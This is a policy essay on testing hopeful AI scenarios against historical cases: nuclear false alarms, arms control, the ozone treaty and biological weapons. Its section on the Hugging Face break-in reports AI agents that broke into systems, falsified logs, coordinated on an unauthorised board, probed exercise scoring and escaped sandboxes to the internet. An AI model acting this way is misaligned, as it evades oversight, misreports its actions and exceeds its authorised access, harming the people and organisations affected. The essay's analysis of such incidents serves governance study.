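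What a scenario must show about nuclear war depends heavily on whether the war would cause a nuclear winter. The theory is that burning cities send up soot, which the sun heats until it rises into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out. There it blocks sunlight for years, cooling the ground and causing harvests to fail even in countries that were not bombed. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people. But in 2018, scientists at Los Alamos, which designs American nuclear weapons, modelled a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot stayed too low to have this effect. Critics replied that the scientists had simulated a fire in a thinly built suburb instead of a dense city.

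Ross (2025) reports in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that scientists mostly agree that a lot of soot in the stratosphere would cool the whole planet, but disagree about how much would get there in a nuclear war. Ross also finds that they tend to divide by employer, with universities and civilian agencies on one side and the weapons laboratories on the other. This split doesn't show who is right, but it is a reason for the two sides to run experiments together, which Ross says the laboratories have avoided.

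A US National Academies committee wrote *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) after Congress asked for an independent review. The committee proposed four war scenarios for future studies, with 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead. It noted that many older studies had assumed tens of thousands of large warheads, more than now exist, and that countries would probably use about half of their weapons in a war. But the committee didn't run its own models, left out radioactive fallout, and didn't say how bad any of the four wars would be. It found that uncertainty grows at every step from the explosion to the effect on harvests, and that fires are among the least understood steps. A United Nations panel is expected to report in 2027.

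So an author can't treat nuclear winter as certain or as refuted. In a scenario where humanity survives a large nuclear war, the survivors need food through what may be several years of bad harvests. They then have to rebuild industry, which Baum and his colleagues thought might never happen. If nuclear winter is real, it should make leaders more reluctant to attack, because their own people would starve, but it wouldn't stop a leader who thought enemy missiles were already in the air.

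### Two false alarms

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker south of Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. Three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet leaders feared an American first strike. Petrov reported a malfunction. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he didn't fully trust the new system. Ground radar showed nothing in the minutes that followed. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight on high clouds for the flames of rocket engines.

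Petrov may have saved the world, as people often say, but he couldn't have launched anything himself, and his superiors would probably have waited for radar confirmation. Procedure therefore gave the Soviet Union at least one more chance to catch the mistake. Luck mattered too. Petrov later said that he had been far from sure, and that colleagues with purely military training might have passed the alarm on as genuine. Frightened leaders would then have had a few minutes to decide whether to launch. It was also lucky that the false signal showed only five missiles, because Petrov's best reason for doubting it was that a real first strike would involve far more.

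On 9 November 1979, the screens at the American air defence headquarters showed a full-scale attack because a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Officers called the more serious kind of conference, and fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, without the president. But when the officers checked the satellites and radars directly, none had detected a missile, and the alarm was over in about six minutes.

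The outcome in 1979 depended mostly on procedure, since any competent officer would have made the same check, but it was lucky that the alarm came outside a crisis. Barrett and his colleagues assume that both governments normally want two types of sensor to agree before they launch, but that in a crisis they would act on one to save time. That would weaken the safeguard just when leaders are most ready to believe an alarm. Under the crisis rule, the satellite alarm of 1983 might have been enough to trigger a launch.

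The safeguards worked both times, but a safe outcome doesn't show how large the danger was. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation publishes a comparison with a glider pilot who keeps repeating a manoeuvre that is 99.9% safe. Each safe landing makes the next attempt feel less dangerous than it is.

### What could lower the risk?

A war could start because a leader decides to attack, because a leader mistakes a false alarm for an attack, or because somebody launches a weapon by accident or without permission. Most safeguards deal with only one or two of these.

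**Hotlines.** The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct link in 1963, after messages during the Cuban crisis had taken hours to arrive. A hotline helps when leaders are misreading each other and have time to talk. It does nothing about a planned attack, and little about a false alarm that leaves six minutes to respond, unless the other leader answers at once and is believed. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to take his American counterpart's call. Even so, the median estimate in the institute's survey was that a secure network linking the leaders of all the nuclear states would cut the risk by 25%, more than any other policy on the list. The median estimate of the network's chance of being built was only 15%, or 25% if somebody spent $500 million promoting it.

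**Longer decision times.** Leaders may have up to half an hour to decide how to respond to a missile from the other side of the world, but no time at all if it comes from a submarine near the coast. In the fault-tree model, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.5% a year if one country credibly kept its submarines far from the other's shores, and to 0.3% if both did. Each country could also take its missiles off alert half the time without revealing which half, so an attacker would never know when it was safe to strike. If both did this, the risk would fall by about half. These measures address false alarms but don't stop a deliberate attack, and in a crisis both governments might hurry to put their forces back on alert.

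**No first use.** China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. If every nuclear state made this promise and planned its forces around it, no country would have to fear a surprise nuclear attack, or that an enemy losing a conventional war would turn to nuclear weapons. But the promise is easy to break. The Soviet Union made it in 1982, and Russia dropped it in 1993. It also doesn't prevent a launch on a false alarm, because the leader who orders it believes the other side has already attacked. And some American allies might build their own bombs if the United States would no longer use nuclear weapons to stop an invasion.

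Inspected reductions in nuclear arsenals mostly make a war smaller, which could decide whether civilisation recovers from it. Inspections also give each government less reason to fear a secret build-up. But a false alarm or a reckless president is about as likely with 500 warheads as with 1,500.

Combining policies would help more. The median expert thought that six of them together, including the communications network and a review by each nuclear state of its safeguards against accidents, would halve the risk. The median superforecaster expected them to cut it by 42%. Halving the experts' estimated risk of 0.25% a year would raise the chance of a century without such a war from 78% to 88%.

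### Would abolition last?

Abolishing nuclear weapons would rule out nuclear war only until someone rebuilt them, and the knowledge of how to do so would remain. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 2009 that in a world without nuclear weapons, perhaps a dozen countries would keep plans to rebuild them quickly, and that any serious crisis could become a race to finish first.

The temptation to hide warheads grows as arsenals shrink. Twenty hidden warheads would change almost nothing between rivals with 1,500 each, but they would give a country a monopoly if its rival had none. Inspectors would find it hard to rule out a hidden stockpile. If a country had produced 100 tonnes of plutonium and could account for 99.5% of it, the missing half tonne would be enough for about a hundred bombs.

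Very small arsenals have a similar problem. In the made-up plan for 2045, every nuclear state keeps at most a hundred warheads. If one state stored all its warheads at three bases, a rival might hope to destroy them in a single surprise attack. A government that feared this might secretly build more warheads or launch early in a crisis.

Jonathan Schell replied to this sort of worry in *The Abolition* (1984). He argued that the ability to rebuild would itself deter cheating, because a country that revealed twenty bombs would soon face rivals with bombs of their own. A small monopoly may also be less useful than it seems. The one the United States had from 1945 to 1949 didn't get the Soviet Union out of Eastern Europe. Governments could stop for some decades at a few hundred warheads each, on submarines that are hard to destroy, and go lower only when inspectors got better at finding hidden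 material.

These replies don't make abolition safe, but it only has to be safer than deterrence. Suppose a race to rearm broke out every fifty years on average, and one race in ten ended in nuclear war. The yearly risk would be 0.2%, close to the experts' figure for today's world. But the two sides would fight with dozens of warheads instead of thousands, so the war would be much less likely to leave humanity unable to recover. An author who chooses abolition should therefore describe what governments do when they first suspect cheating.

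### After New START

In the real world, inspected reductions have stopped. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. Each side could also carry out up to 18 inspections a year, but the pandemic halted them in 2020 and the invasion of Ukraine made them harder to resume, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). The treaty expired in February 2026. Moscow had offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for a while, but according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Washington wasn't interested and wanted a better agreement that included China.

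China says it has far fewer weapons than the United States and Russia and shouldn't have to join yet. The Pentagon projects that it may have 1,000 warheads by 2030. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* reports that Russia wants British and French weapons to count too. France has said it will enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing the size. Equal limits worked for two countries but may not work for five. If the United States wanted as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia wanted as many as the United States, Britain and France combined, no set of numbers would satisfy both. A new treaty would need some other standard, such as letting each country keep enough weapons to retaliate after an attack.

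On 19 November 2026, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised to talk about nuclear risks, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks. Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, traces the sentence to Ronald Reagan, who used it in 1984 and again in a 1985 joint statement with the Soviet Union.

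In 1987 those two countries agreed to scrap a whole class of missiles, so the words can come before actual disarmament. But the five oldest nuclear powers repeated them in January 2022, and Russia invaded Ukraine the next month. In the institute's survey, the median forecast of catastrophe didn't change when participants imagined a summit between rivals. City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration* describes Xi's call in Shenzhen for open channels and ways to manage crises. That call may matter more if it leads to the kind of network the experts favoured.

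The Iran deal ended differently. In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its enrichment of uranium and admit inspectors, and other countries lifted sanctions in return. The United States left in 2018, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the terms. Iran then enriched uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and that autumn the United Nations restored its sanctions and Iran declared the deal over. In 2024 the median nuclear expert gave Iran a 25% chance of getting a bomb by 2030, and thought an Iranian bomb would raise the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by half.

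If an arms treaty in a scenario has an expiry date, the author should say who renews it and why. A treaty without one still has to survive the election of someone who campaigned against it.

### What AI could change

Submarines are the main reason a surprise attack can't succeed, because an attacker can't find them to destroy them. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a scenario in which AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. By 2040 the world would have had a century's worth of progress in that field, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first patrol. The paper presents this as an illustration, not a forecast.

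Better sensors might still not be enough. If a country had eight submarines at sea and its rival had a 90% chance of sinking each, the rival would have only a 43% chance of sinking them all, and one survivor could destroy dozens of cities. But this assumes that the chances are independent, and a breakthrough would probably expose all eight together. When participants in the institute's survey imagined submarines that were easier to detect, their median forecast stayed the same. They may have thought that land-based missiles would deter an attack anyway, or that navies would find new ways to hide their submarines. But they were forecasting only to 2045, and probably few imagined a century of progress in ten years.

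Security experts whom OpenAI interviewed warned that AI may also leave leaders less time to decide, which would undo some of the benefit of moving submarines or lowering alert levels. AI could instead give a president more time to think if it recognised false alarms faster than people do. But such a system would have to learn from simulations, because there has never been a nuclear missile attack to train it on, and a simulation caused the false alarm in 1979.

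In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that human beings should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This rules out machines that launch by themselves, at least between those two countries and while both keep their word. The agreement doesn't provide for inspections, include Russia, or limit what AI may tell the people who decide. In Wagner's Flash Crash War, the trouble comes from AI systems that only give advice. A president who has six minutes to decide, and whose system reports an attack with 97% confidence, may control the decision only in name. Plan A's handover of launch decisions to aligned AI would openly break the 2024 promise, so an author who includes both in a scenario has to explain when the governments gave up the promise and what convinced them it was safe.

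## What do real cases show about warnings, treaties and inspection?

Hopeful scenarios often depend on a warning shot, a harmful but survivable event that reveals a larger danger, such as the Flash Crash War in Wagner's contest entry or the repeated scares in Plan A. The frightened governments then sign and enforce an agreement. Governments did something like this to save the ozone layer. They also signed a treaty against biological weapons, but one of its leading members secretly broke it for almost twenty years.

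### How governments saved the ozone layer

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, would destroy this ozone. Manufacturers used these gases in refrigerators, spray cans and foam because they were cheap, didn't burn and weren't poisonous. Almost nothing breaks CFCs down near the ground, so they drift upwards until ultraviolet light splits them and frees their chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

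The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to research and consultation but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

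Scientists hadn't yet proved that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole, though research flights soon confirmed it. The treaty's members had agreed to review the limits regularly, so they could tighten them as the evidence improved. They eventually banned nearly all CFC production, from 1996 in rich countries and from 2010 in poorer ones.

The treaty was also a bargain for the United States. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites a government estimate that the treaty would cost the country $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing skin cancer. The benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion if the United States had cut its CFCs alone, so it didn't have to trust other countries before it acted. A company that slows its AI research alone is in a much worse position, because a rival's misaligned system could still kill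 its staff and customers.

Regulation helped bring about substitutes for CFCs. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, stopped looking for alternatives around 1980 because they would cost more and nobody would buy them. In 1986 it said it could have some ready in about five years if regulation created a market. A scenario writer therefore doesn't have to assume that the technical solution exists before the agreement. But DuPont's chemists knew roughly what kinds of molecule to look for, and alignment researchers don't have such a clear target.

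Countries also gained by joining. Members stopped buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later stopped buying products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. China and India still stayed out because they expected to need huge numbers of cheap refrigerators. In 1990 the members created a fund to pay poorer countries' extra costs, and both joined soon afterwards. Every member of the United Nations now belongs to the treaty.

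Members of the Montreal Protocol report their own production and face no surprise factory inspections, but scientists can check the total by sampling the air. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen by about 25% since 2012. Another team traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China, where campaigners and journalists had found factories using the gas to make foam. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell.

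It took about five years to catch the cheats, which was tolerable because a few years of extra CFCs delay the ozone layer's recovery only slightly. A weather station in Hawaii can measure CFCs in the air, but it can't detect a secret AI training run, and five years might be far too long to take to discover one.

### The world avoided

People can rarely prove that a policy averted a disaster, because nobody sees what would have happened without it. For the ozone layer, scientists have calculated this. In 2009, Paul Newman, an atmospheric scientist at NASA, and his colleagues published *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* They used a computer model of the atmosphere to simulate both what actually happened and a "world avoided", in which CFCs and similar gases kept increasing by 3% a year from 1974, only about half the growth rate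 of the early 1970s.

In the world avoided, the Earth loses 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. By 2060, summer levels of the ultraviolet light that burns skin have more than doubled in the northern midlatitudes. By 2065, somebody in Washington could get sunburnt in about five minutes. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics holds steady until about 2053, then almost disappears within five years because the air there has become cold enough for the reactions that cause the Antarctic hole.

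This evidence is unusually strong because the model uses measured chemistry and can reproduce the ozone losses that happened. Newman and his colleagues also state exactly what they assume people would have done without regulation, so critics can change that assumption and see how much the result depends on it.

The assumption is still hard to believe, because people who got sunburned in five minutes would surely have demanded a ban well before 2065. The study therefore shows what regulation prevented compared with no regulation at all, while the 1987 treaty deserves credit only for the harm avoided by acting then rather than later. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that many countries had already cut their CFCs by more than the treaty initially required. But delay would have done more harm than it might seem, because some CFCs stay in the air for a century.

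Nobody could yet make a similar calculation for misaligned AI. It would take a tested model of what AI systems do when developers neglect safety, and a defensible guess about how governments and companies would react. Even if an AI treaty prevented a catastrophe in 2031, people in 2045 might still argue that the danger had been imaginary, and voters who have never seen a disaster may get tired of paying for inspectors. If a scenario depends on the treaty lasting, its author should explain who would keep supporting it once people are no longer afraid.

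### Smallpox and biological weapons

Smallpox was still infecting at least ten million people a year when the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign against it in 1967. The Soviet Union had proposed eradicating the disease in 1958 and donated enormous amounts of vaccine. The United States supplied money and many of the campaign's experts. Health workers searched for outbreaks and vaccinated the people around each one, so they didn't have to reach everybody. The last natural infection was in Somalia in 1977.

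Smallpox was unusually well suited to eradication. Anyone could recognise the rash, the virus had no animal host, and the vaccine was cheap and effective. The two superpowers could work together during the Cold War because neither had to give up anything it valued, whereas cooperating on superintelligence would require each government to give up its chance of building it first.

The same two governments were among the first to sign the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. It bans countries from making or storing biological weapons but provides no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking the ban can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action against itself. The Soviet government went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of workers, many of them in a supposedly civilian organisation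 called Biopreparat. According to Ken Alibek, a senior official there who later emigrated to the United States, the programme produced smallpox virus by the tonne.

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected the plant, but some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the official explanation plausible. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, didn't admit that the military was responsible until 1992. Meselson then led a team to the city, and in 1994 they showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. The cause had remained in dispute for thirteen years because investigators couldn't get in.

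The lack of inspections also hurt the side that complied. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, but it had no good way to prove this, and Alibek recalls that he and his colleagues were sure it was cheating too.

Negotiators spent years trying to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, until the United States rejected their draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspectors would miss cheats and expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. These are serious problems, since the same tank can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. Similar doubts apply to inspecting data centres.

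But inspectors did much better with chemical weapons. A separate treaty took effect in 1997, and by 2023 inspectors had confirmed that its members had destroyed all 72,000 tonnes they had declared. Syria joined but hid part of its stockpile, so inspection didn't catch everything. It still gave governments much more information than they had in 1979.

### Covid-19 as a warning

Covid-19 suggests that a terrible event is not enough to make governments prepare for the next one. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021. Vaccine makers did learn that they can develop a new vaccine in less than a year, and many more laboratories can now sequence a virus. In May 2025 the organisation's members adopted a pandemic agreement, but they left its most disputed part, on sharing virus samples and the vaccines made from them, for later talks.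 The United States left the organisation in January 2026. International bodies estimated that preparing for the next pandemic would take another $10.5 billion a year from international donors, but the fund that governments set up for this had raised only about $2 billion by 2024.

South Korea learned more from a much smaller disaster, a 2015 outbreak of MERS, a disease related to Covid-19, that killed 38 people there. The government then changed the rules so that laboratories could use new tests quickly in an emergency, and when Covid-19 arrived in 2020, the country had tests in wide use within weeks. Koreans could say exactly what had gone wrong in 2015, whereas people still disagree about where Covid-19 came from and which restrictions did more good than harm. They can therefore easily draw whatever lesson they already favoured from Covid-19.

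This matters for any scenario in which people need several scares before they act. Suppose each AI incident has a 20% chance of leading to a strong treaty and a 5% chance of being the catastrophe itself, and otherwise changes nothing. The treaty then comes first in 80% of cases and the catastrophe in the other 20%. The odds would probably get worse with each incident, since later ones would involve more capable systems.

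### The break-in at Hugging Face

VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* recounts that in July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. OpenAI and METR both published reports in August. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board. It concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the exercise was scored.

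Many people who worry about misaligned AI had predicted something like this. The agents pursued a good score by means nobody wanted, cooperated and concealed their work. But someone could also see only a badly secured test, and would then repair the security and carry on.

OpenAI did more than that, but much of its response concerned containment. It paused some training for two weeks that summer. In September, another model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models. It then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its monitoring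 and resumed training on 1 October.

Outsiders could check only part of this work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found a flaw that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had repaired every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the repairs. By then, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. According to VOA, Australia said one of the agents had breached a government health data portal.

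OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters reported in September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that in internal tests the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. The decision was probably costly, and it counts against the view that AI companies will release anything they can sell. But OpenAI made the decision itself and can reverse it.

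### What a company's promise is worth

Anthropic once promised to stop developing more capable models if it didn't have adequate safeguards for them. It dropped the promise in February 2026. Semafor and the newsletter *Transformer* reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change is understandable, because a careful company that stops while others continue may only let a careless one take the lead. But a promise to pause only with a significant lead gives little protection in a close race.

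Nine months later, Anthropic delayed its next model anyway. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company would put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. In The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, he calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It is a little longer than the month that typical respondents expected in Kokotajlo's show of hands, but far shorter than the years of delay in Plan A.

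Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on how to make later models more capable. In *Today's AI safety posts*, Reece (2026), a software developer, says this would effectively limit the loop in which AI improves AI. But if a new model arrived every two months, a two-week wait would lengthen the cycle by less than a quarter, and Anthropic could keep using older models for the research in the meantime. Amodei wants Congress to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days, and to give the government the power to stop the development of a model that can't easily be contained.

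On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limiting how much smarter than people AI may become and raising the limits as safety improves. They also asked for common standards, so that a company that takes longer to test its systems doesn't lose out to a faster one. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI said its September pause had hurt it competitively.

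The Montreal negotiators could count tonnes of each gas and multiply by how much ozone a tonne destroys. Regulators could count the days in a waiting period almost as easily. Deciding whether an AI system is two or three times as smart as people would be much harder, especially if it still fails at some simple tasks. A limit on something nobody can measure would lead to repeated disputes about whether a company has broken it.

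### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its main elements as internal controls, audits and board oversight. The Czech news site iDNES.cz reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and praised self-regulation (*Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, 2026).

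The accord now has deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX met officials on 3 December. The companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, and to set minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by then. The controls should keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, which is close to what went wrong in July.

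A date gives journalists and politicians something to check. They will easily see if a company has no auditor on 1 January, but they will find it harder to tell whether an auditor is any good, since the company chooses who to hire and can presumably choose somebody else next year. A company that leaves the accord also loses nothing comparable to the export markets a country lost by staying out of the Montreal Protocol.

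Legislation could add penalties. The Business Times reports that big Democratic gains in the midterm elections have made a safety law more likely. Some Democrats want much stricter limits than Amodei does. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Representative Yassamin Ansari calls for an urgent pause and a ban on superintelligence, while Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

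### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents, with another round of talks due in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him saying the dialogue should also "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

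The Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (United Daily News, 2026) gives 27 November as the date of the next round of US-China talks on AI, but whether it took place is unconfirmed. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposes that the talks move on to what developers must do before they release a system.

The incident channel depends on reporting within each country. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. If a Chinese AI agent broke into an American hospital's computers and its developer kept quiet, officials in Beijing would have nothing to report. Officials who did know might still hesitate to tell a rival about a weakness; the Soviet government lied about Sverdlovsk even though its own citizens were dying.

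Trump and Xi also agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. This makes the agreement weaker than the Biological Weapons Convention.

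A limit on the speed of AI development seems further away. In early December, Chinese government advisers at a forum in Hong Kong rejected the American executives' calls to slow down. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that one of them, Gong Ke, suggested treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reports. Another, Xue Lan, said AI had already begun to improve itself. So experts in both countries recognise the same danger, and they may be able to agree on incident reporting well before they agree on a speed limit.

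A weak agreement can lead to a stronger one, but it doesn't always. The Vienna convention of 1985 was mostly a promise to share research, and thirty months later many of the same governments agreed on real limits. The Biological Weapons Convention began without inspectors and still has none after more than fifty years. After the Vienna convention, new evidence of danger arrived almost immediately, and the limits cost little. New evidence about AI will probably keep arriving too, but limits on AI could cost a great deal.

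### Which conditions hold for AI?

| Condition | Ozone | Smallpox | Biological weapons | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | A measured hole in the ozone layer | A rash anyone could recognise | Accidents that governments could hide | Break-ins, but nothing close to a takeover |
| Few producers | A few large chemical companies | Nobody profited from the disease | Many laboratories could make them | Few companies at the frontier, for now |
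| Affordable substitute | Yes, within a few years | A cheap vaccine took the place of the illness | Other weapons | Only for some uses |
| Independent checks | Air samples | Searches for new cases | None | Some outside evaluators, voluntary audits |
| Gains from complying | Open trade, and money for poorer countries | Freedom from the disease | Few | Few, and a rival may get ahead |

AI's clearest advantage is that it has few producers, though that may change if training gets cheaper. Its harm is visible too, but the ozone hole was a smaller version of the disaster people feared, whereas the break-in at Hugging Face shows that agents can misbehave together. A sceptic can accept that without believing that any system could take over the world.

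The lack of a substitute for AI is a bigger problem. People used CFCs to keep food cold, which a different gas could also do, but customers of AI companies want the capability itself. A tool that only predicts protein structures can replace a general system in some laboratories, but it can't run a business. A full substitute would have to be equally capable and safely aligned, and nobody knows how to align a system that far surpasses people. An agreement on AI may therefore have to hold for years while its members go without something valuable, which nobody had to do under the Montreal Protocol.

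Governments could do more to reward compliance. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries outside it, and a country could escape the restrictions by joining. American limits on AI chips offer no similar exemption. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the Chinese government objected. A Chinese company that adopted every safety measure in the White House accord would still face those restrictions, so the restrictions give it no reason to adopt any.

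The negotiators at Montreal and London created these incentives themselves. They wrote the trade rules and set up the fund, and their limits gave DuPont a reason to finish its research. A scenario writer could have governments do the same for AI, for instance by selling the best chips to any country that accepts inspectors in its data centres. The American government would then have to let its main rival buy hardware that it has spent years trying to withhold, and the writer would have to explain why it changed its policy.

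## How can a scenario's account of survival be tested?

A writer could say only that the American government starts selling its best chips to China because it comes to see that cooperation is in everybody's interest. This could happen, and readers can't easily say what is wrong with it. They would have much more to criticise if the writer described the month in which it happened, including who in Washington objected and what China gave in return.

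The AI Futures Project has turned this into a method called scenario scrutiny, which it later used for Plan A. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) challenges anyone with a proposal for handling advanced AI to write a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better. Being unable to write one is a bad sign, but writing one doesn't show that the proposal is good. The project compares the story to the blueprint and cost estimates that a construction firm submits with a bid. A client can easily rule out a firm without a blueprint, but shouldn't hire a firm just because it has one. Even a one-page story is better than nothing.

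### What writing the story can reveal

The project describes six faults that writing a scenario can expose. One is that there is no actual proposal. Suppose somebody calls for the democratic, multinational development of AGI. A writer has to decide which countries vote, whether India gets more votes than Belgium, and what happens if the members vote to continue when their own engineers want to stop. If the person who made the proposal has no answers, they were only appealing to values that almost everyone shares.

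Other proposals rest on a bad analogy. A government might plan to retrain the people whom AGI replaces because workers who lost their jobs to earlier machines mostly found new ones. But AGI, unlike a power loom, could do many of the new jobs that it helped to create. In a story, an accountant might retrain as an electrician, but the AI systems that replaced the accountants are also doing research on robots, and a few years later robots can wire a house.

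A proposal can also stop before the difficult part. Many American strategies aim to beat China to AGI, and the writer Gwern Branwen asks, "Then what?" The winner might have a year's lead and millions of AGIs. It could use them to hack Chinese projects, ask the United Nations to ban rival systems, sell China a licence, or simply enjoy the economic growth until China catches up. These choices lead to very different futures, and a strategist who proposes only to "win the race" hasn't specified which one they have in mind.

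Writing a scenario also exposes inconsistencies, and the project's team found one in its own draft. They wanted the United States and China in the scenario to agree to a pause before either had built an AI system that outperforms the best human programmers, then realised that a robust agreement would need verification technology, much of which did not yet exist. So they added a crash programme to develop it, named after the American effort to produce Covid-19 vaccines quickly. This changed what they recommend governments do now, because the work has to start years before the agreement.

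A proposal can be sensible and still fail to address the main problem. The project's example is a law that makes AI companies pay for the damage their systems cause. In *AI 2027*, the threat of a lawsuit wouldn't help OpenBrain much in deciding whether to keep using its possibly misaligned system, since there would be no lawsuits after an AI takeover.

Supporters of liability could reply that they never meant it to prevent a takeover, only to make companies more careful in general. The AI Futures Project accepts this, and for modest policies it suggests instead writing a story in which the policy does make the difference, then asking how likely the story is and how far it departs from the writer's usual expectations. For someone who mainly fears that criminals will misuse AI, the story wouldn't have to depart far, because courts and companies would still exist after most crimes.

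The remaining fault is probably the most common in hopeful scenarios: somebody powerful acts against their own interests, and the author doesn't explain why.

### Would everybody really do that?

The project looks for this fault by checking whether the world in the story is in equilibrium, meaning that every government, company and person is already doing whatever serves them best, given what the others are doing and what limits they face. If somebody could gain by doing something else, the author should either let them do it or explain why they don't.

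An author who has two rivals sign a treaty may forget that both were racing until then and still have reasons to want a secret project. Suppose a government values a successful secret project at 100 and would lose 50 if inspectors found it. Cheating is then worthwhile unless the inspectors have more than a two in three chance of finding the project. If the government would lose 200 instead, for example because it would also lose its supply of chips, any chance above one in three is enough to deter it. These numbers are invented, but they show why an author can't judge whether inspections are good enough without knowing the penalty.

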